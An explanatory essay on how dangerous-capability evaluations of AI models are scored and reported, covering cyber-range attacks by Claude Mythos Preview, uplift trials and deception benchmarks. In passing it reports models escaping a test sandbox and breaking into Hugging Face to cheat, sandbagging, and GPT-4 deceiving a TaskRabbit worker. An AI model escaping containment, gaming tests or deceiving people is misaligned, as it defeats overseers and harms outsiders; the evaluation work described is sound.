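# How dangerous-capability evaluations report skilled harmful performance

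## What does it mean for a model to do well at a harmful task?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can carry out a task that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network, deceiving a person or helping somebody produce a pathogen. AI developers run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and independent groups run their own. The results inform decisions about whether to release the model and how closely to guard it. Successful runs are awkward to write up because the writer has to say both that the work was skilled and that it would harm someone outside the test.

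In April 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, described such a success in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Its testers told Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, to attack The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated computer network for practising attacks) that imitates a corporate network. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), an attacker has to scout the network, exploit weak points, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and extract sensitive data from a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps over all ten.

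Those three runs were skilled attacks, and the same actions against a real company would have stolen its passwords and copied its database. The skill of an attack and the harm it does have to be judged separately. An intruder who opens a hospital's records with a default password shows almost no skill and may do terrible damage, while a brilliant attack on an empty test server hurts nobody. Someone who learns only that the model finished all 32 steps knows a good deal about its ability but very little about the harm that ability would do.

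The everyday word "good" hides the difference between skill and moral worth. Aristotle, in *Metaphysics*, remarks that we call a doctor or a flute-player complete when their skill lacks nothing, and that we extend this usage to bad things, even speaking of "a good thief". Peter Geach, in *Good and Evil* (1956), analyzed the logic of this usage. A red car is red and is a car, but a big flea is not a big animal, because "big" there means big for a flea. Geach held that "good" always works like "big", so calling a man a good burglar describes his burgling without commending him, and a good chess move is not for that reason a good human act. Charles Pigden, in *Geach on 'Good'* (1990), disputes the "always", because a nuclear missile may be a very good missile and people can still understand the thought that it is simply evil. This dispute matters a lot in moral philosophy but less for reading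 a test report, since both philosophers accept that a thing can be good of its kind without being good.

### The parts of an evaluation

The *task* is what the model has to accomplish, here stealing the database's contents. The *environment* is where it works, here a virtual network with the attack tools of Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing. Readers also need to know the exact version of the *model*, because developers keep training models under the same name. In May 2026, AISI tested a newer checkpoint (a saved version) of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, double the April figure.

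*Elicitation* covers whatever the testers do to bring out the model's best performance, including their choice of prompts, tools, budget, and the software that lets the model act and see the results. AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), and performance was still rising at that limit. The score of 3 out of 10 therefore applies to that budget, and the testers expected a larger one to improve it.

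The *grader* is the program, model or person that decides whether a run (one attempt at one task) succeeded. In a capture-the-flag task, a security exercise where the goal is to recover a hidden string, the grader only needs to check the string. In a range with 32 steps, it also needs to record partial progress. The *transcript* is the full record of what the model wrote and did during the run, and without it nobody can check how the model got its result. The last item is the *report*, which people in the field usually call a system card when a developer publishes one about its own model.

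### Capability, propensity and safeguards

Mythos Preview attacked because AISI told it to. The run is evidence of the model's capability, meaning what it can do when it tries and nothing blocks it, but provides almost no evidence of its propensity, meaning what it tends to do without anyone asking. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) based their proposal for how to evaluate models on this distinction in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) likewise recommended that developers assess a model's dangerous capabilities and its controllability separately.

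Deception shows why it is useful to separate how well a model can do something harmful from how often it does it. Shevlane and colleagues describe the capability as a set of skills: making up believable falsehoods, predicting how a lie will affect a listener, and keeping track of what to withhold. A model could have all of these skills and never lie unless a user asked it to, while a model that is bad at lying might lie constantly.

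Carter Musheno distinguishes danger from misalignment in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. A model that obediently helps a criminal is dangerous but not misaligned, because it does what its user wants, while a model that breaks rules in an effort to be helpful may be misaligned but quite harmless. The two problems can also occur together. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its internal cyber evaluations had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. The break-in took much the same kind of skill as The Last Ones requires, but nobody had asked the models to attack Hugging Face.

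Safeguards are separate from capability. They include refusal training, classifiers (programs that screen what goes into and comes out of a model) and other measures that stop a deployed model from giving harmful help. Capability evaluators often try to remove their effect. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry body's survey of practice, describes "low-refusal" versions of models that developers keep only for testing. The rationale is that even attackers with few resources can get past ordinary safety training. Scores from these tests therefore measure a version of the model that ordinary customers may never use.

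### Where the practice came from, and who does it now

A few such tests already existed when Shevlane and colleagues wrote in May 2023. ARC Evals, the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, had tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation, roughly the ability to escape control, earn money and run further copies of AI systems. OpenAI and its outside testers had tested GPT-4 on cyber operations and on buying certain chemicals. In one ARC test, GPT-4 wrote deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring odd-job help. Because the worker was a real person, the line between inside and outside the test is less clear for deception than for a simulated network. Shevlane and colleagues list distress to such workers among the hazards of evaluation.

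By December 2023, Google's *Gemini* (2023) report had a section on dangerous capabilities, with tests of hacking, persuasion and deception of human participants, and self-proliferation. The larger Gemini models solved entry-level capture-the-flag tasks, but all the models struggled with challenges that needed longer exploration and planning. *FUSE* (2026) describes a 2024 paper by Mary Phuong and colleagues as making the Shevlane framework operational in tests of cyber skill, self-proliferation and self-reasoning.

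Today the large developers run these tests under their own published safety frameworks; the Frontier Model Forum lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. AISI has tracked cyber capabilities since 2023, and METR, an independent organisation, tests models on long autonomous tasks. *FUSE* criticises existing work because it is often tied to one developer or one capability, or comes as separate measurements that nobody can combine into a single profile. This is a fair criticism of the numbers, and it also applies to the words used to report results.

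### Why "pass", "fail" and "best score" mislead

The word "fail" is used in opposite senses. Shevlane and colleagues recommend that developers avoid training models that "fail the evaluations", meaning models with alarming results. Frontier Model Forum uses it for models that lack the skill tested in a bottleneck assessment, which tests for a particular skill that experts think would remove an obstacle to severe harm. A headline that a model passed its cyber evaluation could therefore mean either that it broke into the network or that it was safe to release.

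The word "best" has the same problem. On an ordinary benchmark, the best model is the one with the highest score. In what Frontier Model Forum calls a relative capability assessment, the developer hopes the new model will score consistently lower than an older one already judged safe. AISI's post still uses the language of ordinary benchmarks. It calls Claude Opus 4.6, at 16 steps, the "next best performing model", and it counts Mythos Preview's failure on a second range, Cooling Tower, among that model's "limitations". Cooling Tower simulates an attack on operational technology, the systems that run industrial machinery, so most people would be glad that the model failed.

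"Doing well" can also refer to either a model's average performance or its best attempt. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports tests of machine-learning research in which the model's average was below the human baseline, but in two cases its best attempts beat the best solutions by human experts. An employer who wants dependable work will look at the average, while an attacker who can easily try again may need only one good attempt.

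So a high score can be read as praise or as a warning. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* took the AISI result as a warning about the speed of AI development. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports sceptics' suspicion that Anthropic was exaggerating. The suspicion is understandable, because a company that calls its model too dangerous to release freely is also telling the world how good the model is. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported that AISI had found the model can't reliably attack hardened networks. AISI had said only that it could not be sure how the model would fare against a well-defended system, because its test ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

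Low scores are, if anything, harder to interpret. The model may be unable to do the task, it may have refused, or the testers may not have found the prompts and tools that would have let it succeed. The Frontier Model Forum adds that the model may be underperforming deliberately, which is known as sandbagging. Missing the right prompts is a realistic concern. Shevlane and colleagues note that GPT-3 had been around for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to write out its reasoning step by step could significantly improve its performance, a capability nobody had noticed until then.

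Mythos Preview's April score of zero on Cooling Tower was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems. AISI cautioned at the time that the result did not show the model to be bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the range. In May the newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. This does not prove that the April version already had the ability, since the newer checkpoint may have been more capable.

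Pass/fail scoring also hides partial success. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can get 90% of a procedure right, slip at the last step and receive zero. In The Last Ones, ten attempts averaged 22 steps, or about 220 in total, and the three complete runs account for 96 of those. The seven "failures" therefore averaged roughly 18 steps each, which is more than Opus 4.6 averaged overall, and a company would not call an attack that got so far into its network a failure.

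### When a skill becomes a danger

Even a sound score whose meaning everyone agrees on does not show that the model is dangerous. CSIS's test is whether the skill materially weakens a constraint on some credible path to harm, and the answer depends on who is using it. In Musheno's analogy, the ladder is what an actor already has (money, expertise, materials and access), and the gate is the point at which a given harm becomes feasible for that actor. The gate's height represents how difficult the harm is to bring about, not how bad it would be. AI can add rungs to the ladder. A novice, a well-equipped laboratory and a state start at different heights, so the same new rung may be useless to one of them and decisive for another.

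Biology gives the clearest example of how helping someone plan a harmful task may not help them carry it out. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants found that AI had no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage laboratory work. The trial is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, because it used models from mid-2025 and a null result from 153 people can't rule out a modest effect.

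Gekker and colleagues want designers to settle such matters before they build a test. In their worked example, an official deciding whether to allow a model's deployment worries that software developers who work inside critical infrastructure might turn against it. The model's skill at moving from one machine to the next matters a great deal in this case, but its skill at scouting the target from outside hardly matters, because an insider already knows the target. The model's malicious code, however clever it looked, would probably do no damage in a monitored network if basic security products would catch it first.

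Shevlane and colleagues propose a blunter rule, which is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. The rule ignores who the user is. That seems reasonable for deciding how strongly to guard a model, since a developer can't know everyone who will get hold of it. But it is a poor way to estimate how much risk the model adds, because some users could already do the damage without it.

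In The Last Ones, AISI gave the model network access and included no defenders. Mythos Preview replaced the skilled labour needed to take over a network after getting into it. This would greatly help an untrained criminal with a stolen password, and would presumably be less useful to an intelligence service with its own hackers. A company's security team could use the same skill to find vulnerabilities before attackers do. AISI drew the narrow conclusion that the model can, on its own, attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable business systems once someone has given it access.

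## How is skill at a harmful task turned into a number?

Claude Mythos Preview attempted The Last Ones ten times in April 2026. Its success rate was 30% counting completed attacks and 69% counting steps, since it averaged 22 of the 32. Evaluators can also use several other measures, and the choice matters because some reflect the model's skill while others mostly reflect the damage.

### All or nothing

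An all-or-nothing grader gives a run a score of 1 if it completed the task and 0 otherwise, which leaves little room for disagreement about the score. This is often the right rule for theft, because an intruder who crosses most of a network without reaching the database has no data to sell.

The weakness of scoring a model by how often it finishes a long task is that small differences in skill become large differences in score. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model completes each of the attack's 32 steps with the same probability q, and that one failure ends the attack. Its chance of finishing is q^32. A model with q = 96.3% finishes 30% of the time, and one with q = 98.4% finishes 60%. So the May checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished 6 of 10 attempts, might have been only about two percentage points more reliable at each step than the April checkpoint.

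For the same reason, results on short tasks don't reliably predict results on long ones. In April, Mythos Preview also succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which test particular skills in isolation. The security company Irregular describes its benchmark of full attack scenarios in *CyScenarioBench* and reports that models often do well at separate jobs such as network analysis, then fail when they have to put the jobs in order or recover from their own mistakes.

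Ten runs are also very few. The Wilson interval, a standard way of putting a range around a proportion from a small sample, covers the underlying success rates that fit the observed result reasonably well. For a proportion p̂ from n runs, its two ends are

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 3 successes in 10, the interval runs from about 11% to 60%. The April model might complete the attack only rarely, or it might complete it more often than not.

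The May result of 6 in 10 has an interval from 31% to 83%, which overlaps heavily with April's. If the two checkpoints were equally good, chance alone would split their nine successes in twenty attempts at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 about 37% of the time. The results on The Last Ones are therefore weak evidence by themselves that the newer checkpoint was better. Cooling Tower strengthens the case, since only the newer checkpoint completed it, but it did so in only 3 of 10 attempts, and a model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of up to 28%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) also reports that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, which is too little evidence to rank it against either version of Mythos Preview.

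More runs would narrow the interval, to between 21% and 41% if a model succeeded in 24 of 80 attempts. A full-length run with Claude Opus 4.6 costs roughly $85, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), so 80 would cost about $6,800. This seems a modest price for a number that governments and companies act on, though it leaves out staff time, and newer models may cost more. But the extra runs would only reduce the uncertainty that comes from luck on one simulated network, and would not show how the model does on a different one.

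### How far the attack got

No model had finished the range called The Last Ones before April, so an all-or-nothing grader would have given every earlier model zero. Counting the steps each model completed shows how they differ. The range has 4 subnets (separate sections of the network) and about 20 machines. AISI marks named milestones along the route, so readers can see roughly where each model tends to stop.

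Step counts can also help explain why runs fail. If Mythos Preview had been equally likely to fail at every step, a completion rate of 30% would imply that its failed runs stopped after about 12 steps on average, but they averaged roughly 18. This suggests that the model got stuck at a few hard steps late in the attack, although it is a rough inference from only seven failed runs. If so, a modest improvement at one of those steps could raise the completion rate sharply, and an evaluator who had recorded only "3 of 10" would have no warning.

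It is harder to tell why a model stalls. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one anybody can download and run), kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stopped making progress. AISI points out that the step counts do not show whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. How far behind the model appeared also depended on the test. On short tasks it matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older, but on The Last Ones it only got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

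A score based on the percentage of steps completed depends on how the designers divided up the attack. Cooling Tower has 7 steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, so each step counts for 14% of the total, compared with 3% in The Last Ones. The steps also differ in how harmful they are. An intruder who steals many employees' credentials without reaching the database earns partial credit on the range, but could do serious damage with those credentials in a real company.

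### Success in at least one of several tries

An attacker who can retry after a failure cares about the chance of succeeding at least once. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 0.3 and k = 10, this is about 97%. Uncertainty about p makes this result uncertain too, so an interval of 11% to 60% for one try becomes about 68% to nearly 100% for ten.

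Many published scores already include retries. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, a test based on real software flaws, gave each agent up to three attempts. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, whose project at Anthropic tested whether models could steal cryptocurrency, counted the best of eight attempts. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* measures reach and reliability separately. A task is within a model's reach if the model solves it in at least two of five attempts, which excludes lucky one-offs. Reliability is the share of attempts that succeed on the tasks within reach. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, newer models improved on both measures.

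Some attackers can retry freely. Someone looking for a flaw in downloaded software works on a private copy, where nobody sees the failures. Someone targeting a smart contract, a program that holds and moves money on a blockchain, can similarly copy the blockchain's state to a local machine, try exploits there, and attack the real contract only when one works. A criminal who doesn't care which company to rob can move on to another after each failure.

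If a company monitors its network, a failed intrusion may set off an alert, after which staff change passwords, disconnect machines and look for the hole. Suppose each try has a 30% chance of success (p = 0.3) and each failure has a probability d of ending the campaign. With up to ten tries, the chance of eventual success is 97% if d is zero, about 80% if d is 10%, 46% if d is 50%, and 30% if every failure ends the campaign. The tests on The Last Ones provide no estimate of d, because nobody was defending AISI's network. For a defended company, the lack of an estimate matters at least as much as the small number of runs.

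The independence assumption can be wrong in either direction. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a RAND Corporation study, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) saw one AI model exploit the progress that a different model had already made on a target, which saved it time and money. Second tries might therefore succeed more often than first ones. But a 30% success rate across many companies could also mean that the model can always break into 30% of them and never into the rest. In that case, ten tries at one company would be no better than one.

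Retrying helps most when the attacker can tell which attempt worked. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* found that repeated submissions added 25 percentage points when models learned whether each answer was correct, and 9 points when they did not. AISI's cyber tests gave models this feedback. Hackers often get it immediately, since they can see whether a stolen password opens the account, but somebody following a model's instructions in a laboratory may wait days to learn that a step went wrong.

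### Time horizon

Success rates depend on which tasks the evaluator picked, so a model can score 90% on an easy set and 10% on a hard one. METR's answer, set out in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), was to express ability as a length of time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR times skilled people on each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful attempts as the task's length, t. It converts each model's results into successes and failures, and fits the curve

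p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The fit gives each model two numbers, h and β. The horizon h is the value of t at which the expression in the brackets is zero, so p is 50%. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

If β is 1 and the logarithms are natural, the formula reduces to p = h/(h + t). A model with a one-hour horizon would then succeed at 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. This slope is fairly realistic, because METR found that models' 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than their 50% horizons. On this curve, the model would be 99% reliable only at tasks of about 36 seconds, so "a one-hour time horizon" can mislead readers who take it to mean that the model will do an hour's work dependably.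 An attacker who can retry freely might still find a 20% chance at four-hour tasks good enough.

The human times are less reliable than they look. When METR tested the method on its own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues as the people who regularly maintained it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that the lengths of 29% of METR's 228 tasks are expert estimates, because METR could not obtain valid timings. They also refitted the data without assuming that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for AI, and found that difficulty hardly rose between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of about 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

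AISI applies the time-horizon method to hacking, using an 80% success rate and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Under these settings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes, and in February 2026 AISI estimated that the horizon of leading models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, which tested ten security professionals for comparison. The study estimated horizons of about three hours at a 50% success rate for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, and a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. The two doubling times are close, but the horizons are not comparable because the success rates, tasks and token limits differ.

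The models then became too capable for AISI's tasks to measure their time horizons reliably. The longest task would take a human expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit. Fitting a logistic curve requires failures to locate the point at which success starts to drop. If a model never fails at the longest tasks, the results do little to distinguish a horizon of 20 hours from one of 200, and the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve beyond the last task. The small number of long tasks adds to the uncertainty, because even a model that could solve only 80% of all tasks of that length would have about a one-in-four chance of solving all six in a random sample.

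AISI found that without the token limit, success rates were so high that it could not calculate horizons. It kept the limit so that it could still compare models over time. The published horizons therefore describe models working with one-fortieth of the tokens that AISI allows on its ranges, and they understate what a well-funded attacker could get from the models. They can also overstate a model's ability, because succeeding by cheating lengthens its horizon. Human time is also a poor proxy for harm, because some very damaging break-ins take a person about a minute.

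### What a success costs

Cost shows who could afford an attack. The expected cost of one success is the cost of a run divided by the success rate. If a model cost $85 per run and finished The Last Ones 30% of the time, each complete takeover would cost about $283 on average. AISI estimates that an expert would need 20 hours to do the same job, so the expert would have to work for about $14 an hour to match that cost.

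Cost comparisons are easy to get wrong, because cheap runs may never succeed. A run of 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. AISI also compared costs on short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. This comparison is fair for easy work, but it leaves out every task that only the more expensive model can solve reliably. On The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far as Sonnet 4.5, so its $1.19 runs would probably be poor value for someone who wanted the database.

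The cost of finding an unknown flaw includes the searches that find nothing. Xiao and colleagues ran GPT-5 once on each of 2,849 recently deployed smart contracts with no known vulnerabilities, at an average of $1.22 per run and $3,476 in total. The model found two contracts it could exploit, which works out to $1,738 per exploit. Each exploit brought in an average of $1,847 in simulated money, for an average profit of $109. Both $1.22 per run and $1,738 per exploit are accurate figures, but only the second accounts for the thousands of failed runs it took to find the exploits. Xiao and colleagues expect the cost per exploit to fall sharply, because attackers can skip unpromising contracts and newer models need fewer tokens.

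An attack can cost very little when the target already contains flaws. Sperisen and colleagues gave their capture-the-flag challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

### What the attacker gets

Two benchmarks from 2025 measure the result of an attack in dollars. One of them, *BountyBench*, uses 40 flaws for which companies had paid researchers bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting a vulnerability. The bounties ranged from $10 to $30,485. OpenAI's coding agent, running its o3 model, found only 12.5% of the flaws when it had to search for them unaided, and these were worth $3,720 in bounties. When told what was wrong, it repaired 90% of the flaws, worth $14,152. The same agent running o4-mini also repaired 90%, but it fixed a slightly different set, worth $14,422. These values reflect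 what companies pay to have flaws reported, and a thief might get far more from the same flaw, or nothing.

SCONE-bench, built by Xiao and colleagues, counts the money a model steals in simulation from 405 smart contracts that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. This reveals differences in skill that a pass-or-fail score would hide. On one contract, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both solved the task, but GPT-5 stole $1.12 million, while Opus 4.5, which went on to look for other places where the same flaw applied, stole $3.5 million.

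However, Xiao and colleagues found that an exploit's earnings depended mainly on how much money the contract held at the time. They tried several measures of an exploit's complexity, and none correlated meaningfully with earnings. Among the contracts that attackers exploited after the models' training data ended, two flaws accounted for 92% of the total value. One of the new flaws GPT-5 found was worth about $2,500 when the team tested it in October 2025 and would have been worth nearly $19,000 in June, though exploiting it required the same skill in both months.

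Totals from different benchmarks are therefore almost useless for comparing models. In SCONE-bench, ten models together took $550.1 million from the full set of 405 contracts, but the best exploits of three leading models came to only $4.6 million on the contracts that postdated their training data. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a later test of the same kind, reports that an agent running GPT-5.5 took $57.4 million across 200 cases, at a cost of $2.39 per case. That total is about a tenth of the first figure and twelve times the second, but neither difference measures a change in hacking skill. Dollar values are useful for estimating possible losses, but comparing skill requires using the same contracts and reporting the success rate as well.

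### Uplift

The measures so far score a model working on its own. When a person has to do part of the work, evaluators also want to know the model's uplift, or how much better people do with it than with the tools they already had. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines uplift as a ratio, U, which is the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people without it. The paper recommends testing people with ordinary tools, people with AI, and the AI alone. Without the AI-alone condition, it's hard to tell whether the people contributed anything or just passed on the model's answer.

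The ratio is easy to read but doesn't show the unaided success rate. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 20% to 100% both give U = 5, although the second adds many more people who could do harm. If nobody succeeds unaided, the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has given people an ability they lacked, but in a small trial one lucky participant could produce the same result.

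In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the 153-person laboratory trial that found AI had no significant effect on whether people completed the work. They describe the trial as the largest and longest of its kind. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, people with minimal laboratory experience worked on tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used an adeno-associated virus, which is not known to cause disease, as a stand-in for a dangerous one. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 used the internet without AI.

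Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. This gives U = 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial's designers had expected completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. But the interval excludes a fivefold uplift, Vaccaro and colleagues' example of the smallest effect a safety study should be designed to detect, so a very large uplift looks unlikely for these novices using these models.

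The results favoured AI more when partial progress was counted, just as Mythos Preview scored better on steps than on completed attacks. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 68.8% of its members grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the others. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated a 1.4-fold uplift on a typical task. The range around that estimate, 0.74 to 2.62, is compatible with a modest benefit or none.

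Leading models were already beating experts on biology benchmarks, which would have suggested a more dramatic result. But those benchmarks consist largely of questions that experts wrote in technical language, and a novice may not know what to ask or recognise a wrong answer. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. People with AI requested their first materials sooner, but they were no more likely to request the right ones. Participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that skills such as keeping cells free of contamination may be easier to learn from a demonstration than from text.

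In hacking, the work left to the human has shrunk quickly. In an earlier RAND study, people using chatbots from August 2025 gained no statistically significant uplift, and they almost never solved the harder challenges, even with eight hours. By April 2026, an agent could solve the same challenges with simple prompts and someone to restart it when a process hung. For that kind of work, the agent's own score is now a reasonable guide to what a novice could achieve with it. In the biology trial, participants still had to do the laboratory work themselves, which a benchmark that tests only the model does not measure.

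## How is successful deception measured?

A lie succeeds when someone comes to believe something false. A grader cannot check for that belief as it would for a hidden string, because a transcript records only words. GPT-4's messages to the TaskRabbit worker show that it wrote something deceptive, but not what the worker believed afterwards or whether the worker would have helped anyway.

In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), models play a seller who wants a buyer to come and see a house. Suppose the house has no garage, but the buyer ends the conversation thinking it has one. The buyer may have assumed this from the start, or the model may have misread the description of the house and made an honest mistake. If the model did lie, a buyer who says the house sounds lovely may still have noticed the lie.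 To tell these cases apart, an evaluator needs to record what the model held to be true, what it said, what the buyer believed before and after, and whether the buyer noticed anything wrong.

### Telling lies from mistakes

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief and is meant to make somebody accept it as true. Because people disagree about whether language models believe anything in the human sense, the benchmark defines a belief as the answer a model gives consistently when it has no reason to give another. The testers ask a neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no matters, add two indirect questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief. They then raise the same matter in a situation where a falsehood would be convenient, such as drafting a press statement. Another model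 translates each answer into a definite claim, and a program compares the claims. The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, and the automated labels matched theirs 86.4% of the time.

For example, the American poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%. A model that gives 4% both in the press statement and in answer to the neutral questions is mistaken, but a model that answers the neutral questions with 11.4% and writes 4% in the press statement has lied. Fact-checking the press statements would not distinguish the two cases, because both statements give the same wrong figure.

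Models can become more knowledgeable without becoming more honest. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that training compute correlated positively with accuracy (0.87) and negatively with honesty (−0.60). A developer that tested honesty with a factual quiz could therefore report steady improvement while its models lied more.

MASK covers only explicit falsehoods, so it wouldn't count a seller as lying for answering a question about the garage by praising the large driveway, though this may well mislead the buyer. The benchmark also doesn't check intent separately, because its designers built the motive to mislead into each scenario.

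### What the listener ends up believing

Abdulhai and colleagues score deception by how far the listener's beliefs end up from the truth. An earlier measure counted how much those beliefs changed, so a lie and an honest answer could get the same score. Suppose a house has no garage, and a buyer starts out 50% sure that it has one. A lie might raise this to 90%, and an honest answer might lower it to 10%. Both move the belief by 40 points, but the buyer ends up 90 points from the truth after the lie and only 10 after the honest answer. In the researchers' tests, distance from the truth matched human judgments of deception more closely than any of the existing measures they tried.

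The evaluator also needs to know what the buyer believed before the conversation, because the distance between the buyer's final belief and the truth may include a mistake the buyer already held. But comparing one buyer's beliefs before and after the conversation can't show what an honest seller would have achieved with the same person. To estimate that, the evaluator needs to compare two groups of people.

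### The effect of a lie is a difference

The basic measure is the share of targets who believe the falsehood when the model deceives them, minus the share who believe it when the model is honest. With invented numbers, if 45% of people believe the falsehood after talking to the deceptive model and 30% believe it after talking to the honest one, the effect is

45% − 30% = 15 percentage points.

Reporting only the 45% would make the model look three times as effective as it was. Sample size also matters, because the 95% interval around the 15-point difference runs from about 2 to 28 points with 100 people in each group, but from about 11 to 19 with 1,000.

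Some studies report odds ratios instead. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), people talked to models with hidden incentives, and harmful incentives roughly doubled the odds that a person would shift toward the harmful belief. Like an uplift ratio, an odds ratio doesn't show the underlying rates. Doubling the odds raises a 30% rate to 46%, but a 2% rate only to about 4%. The paper also reports an average belief change of 15.8 points, which ignores direction and so includes people who moved away from the harmful belief.

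### Deception on instruction

Testers measure how well a model can deceive by telling it to deceive, just as AISI told Mythos Preview to attack a network. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 888 people took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers. Some took it alone, and the others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for success. On each question, the persuader had secret instructions to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one.

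People who took the quiz alone got 29.8% of the answers wrong. The error rate was 44.9% when Claude argued for the wrong answer and 17.6% when it argued for the right one. Claude's deception added 15.1 points compared with no conversation, or 27.3 points compared with an honest Claude. The first figure better measures the harm to someone who would otherwise have had no adviser. The second measures the difference between a deceptive adviser and an honest one, and it is large partly because the honest Claude actively argued for the right answer. A report that gives only one of these figures needs to specify the baseline.

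Human persuaders who argued for the wrong answer raised the error rate by 7.8 points, about half as much as Claude did. The trial tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so it is weak evidence of how persuasive models are in late 2026. The quiz takers also knew that their partner might be an AI and might be unhelpful, and few fraud victims get such a warning. A wrong answer is only a rough sign of a false belief, since each question had two options and some people were presumably guessing.

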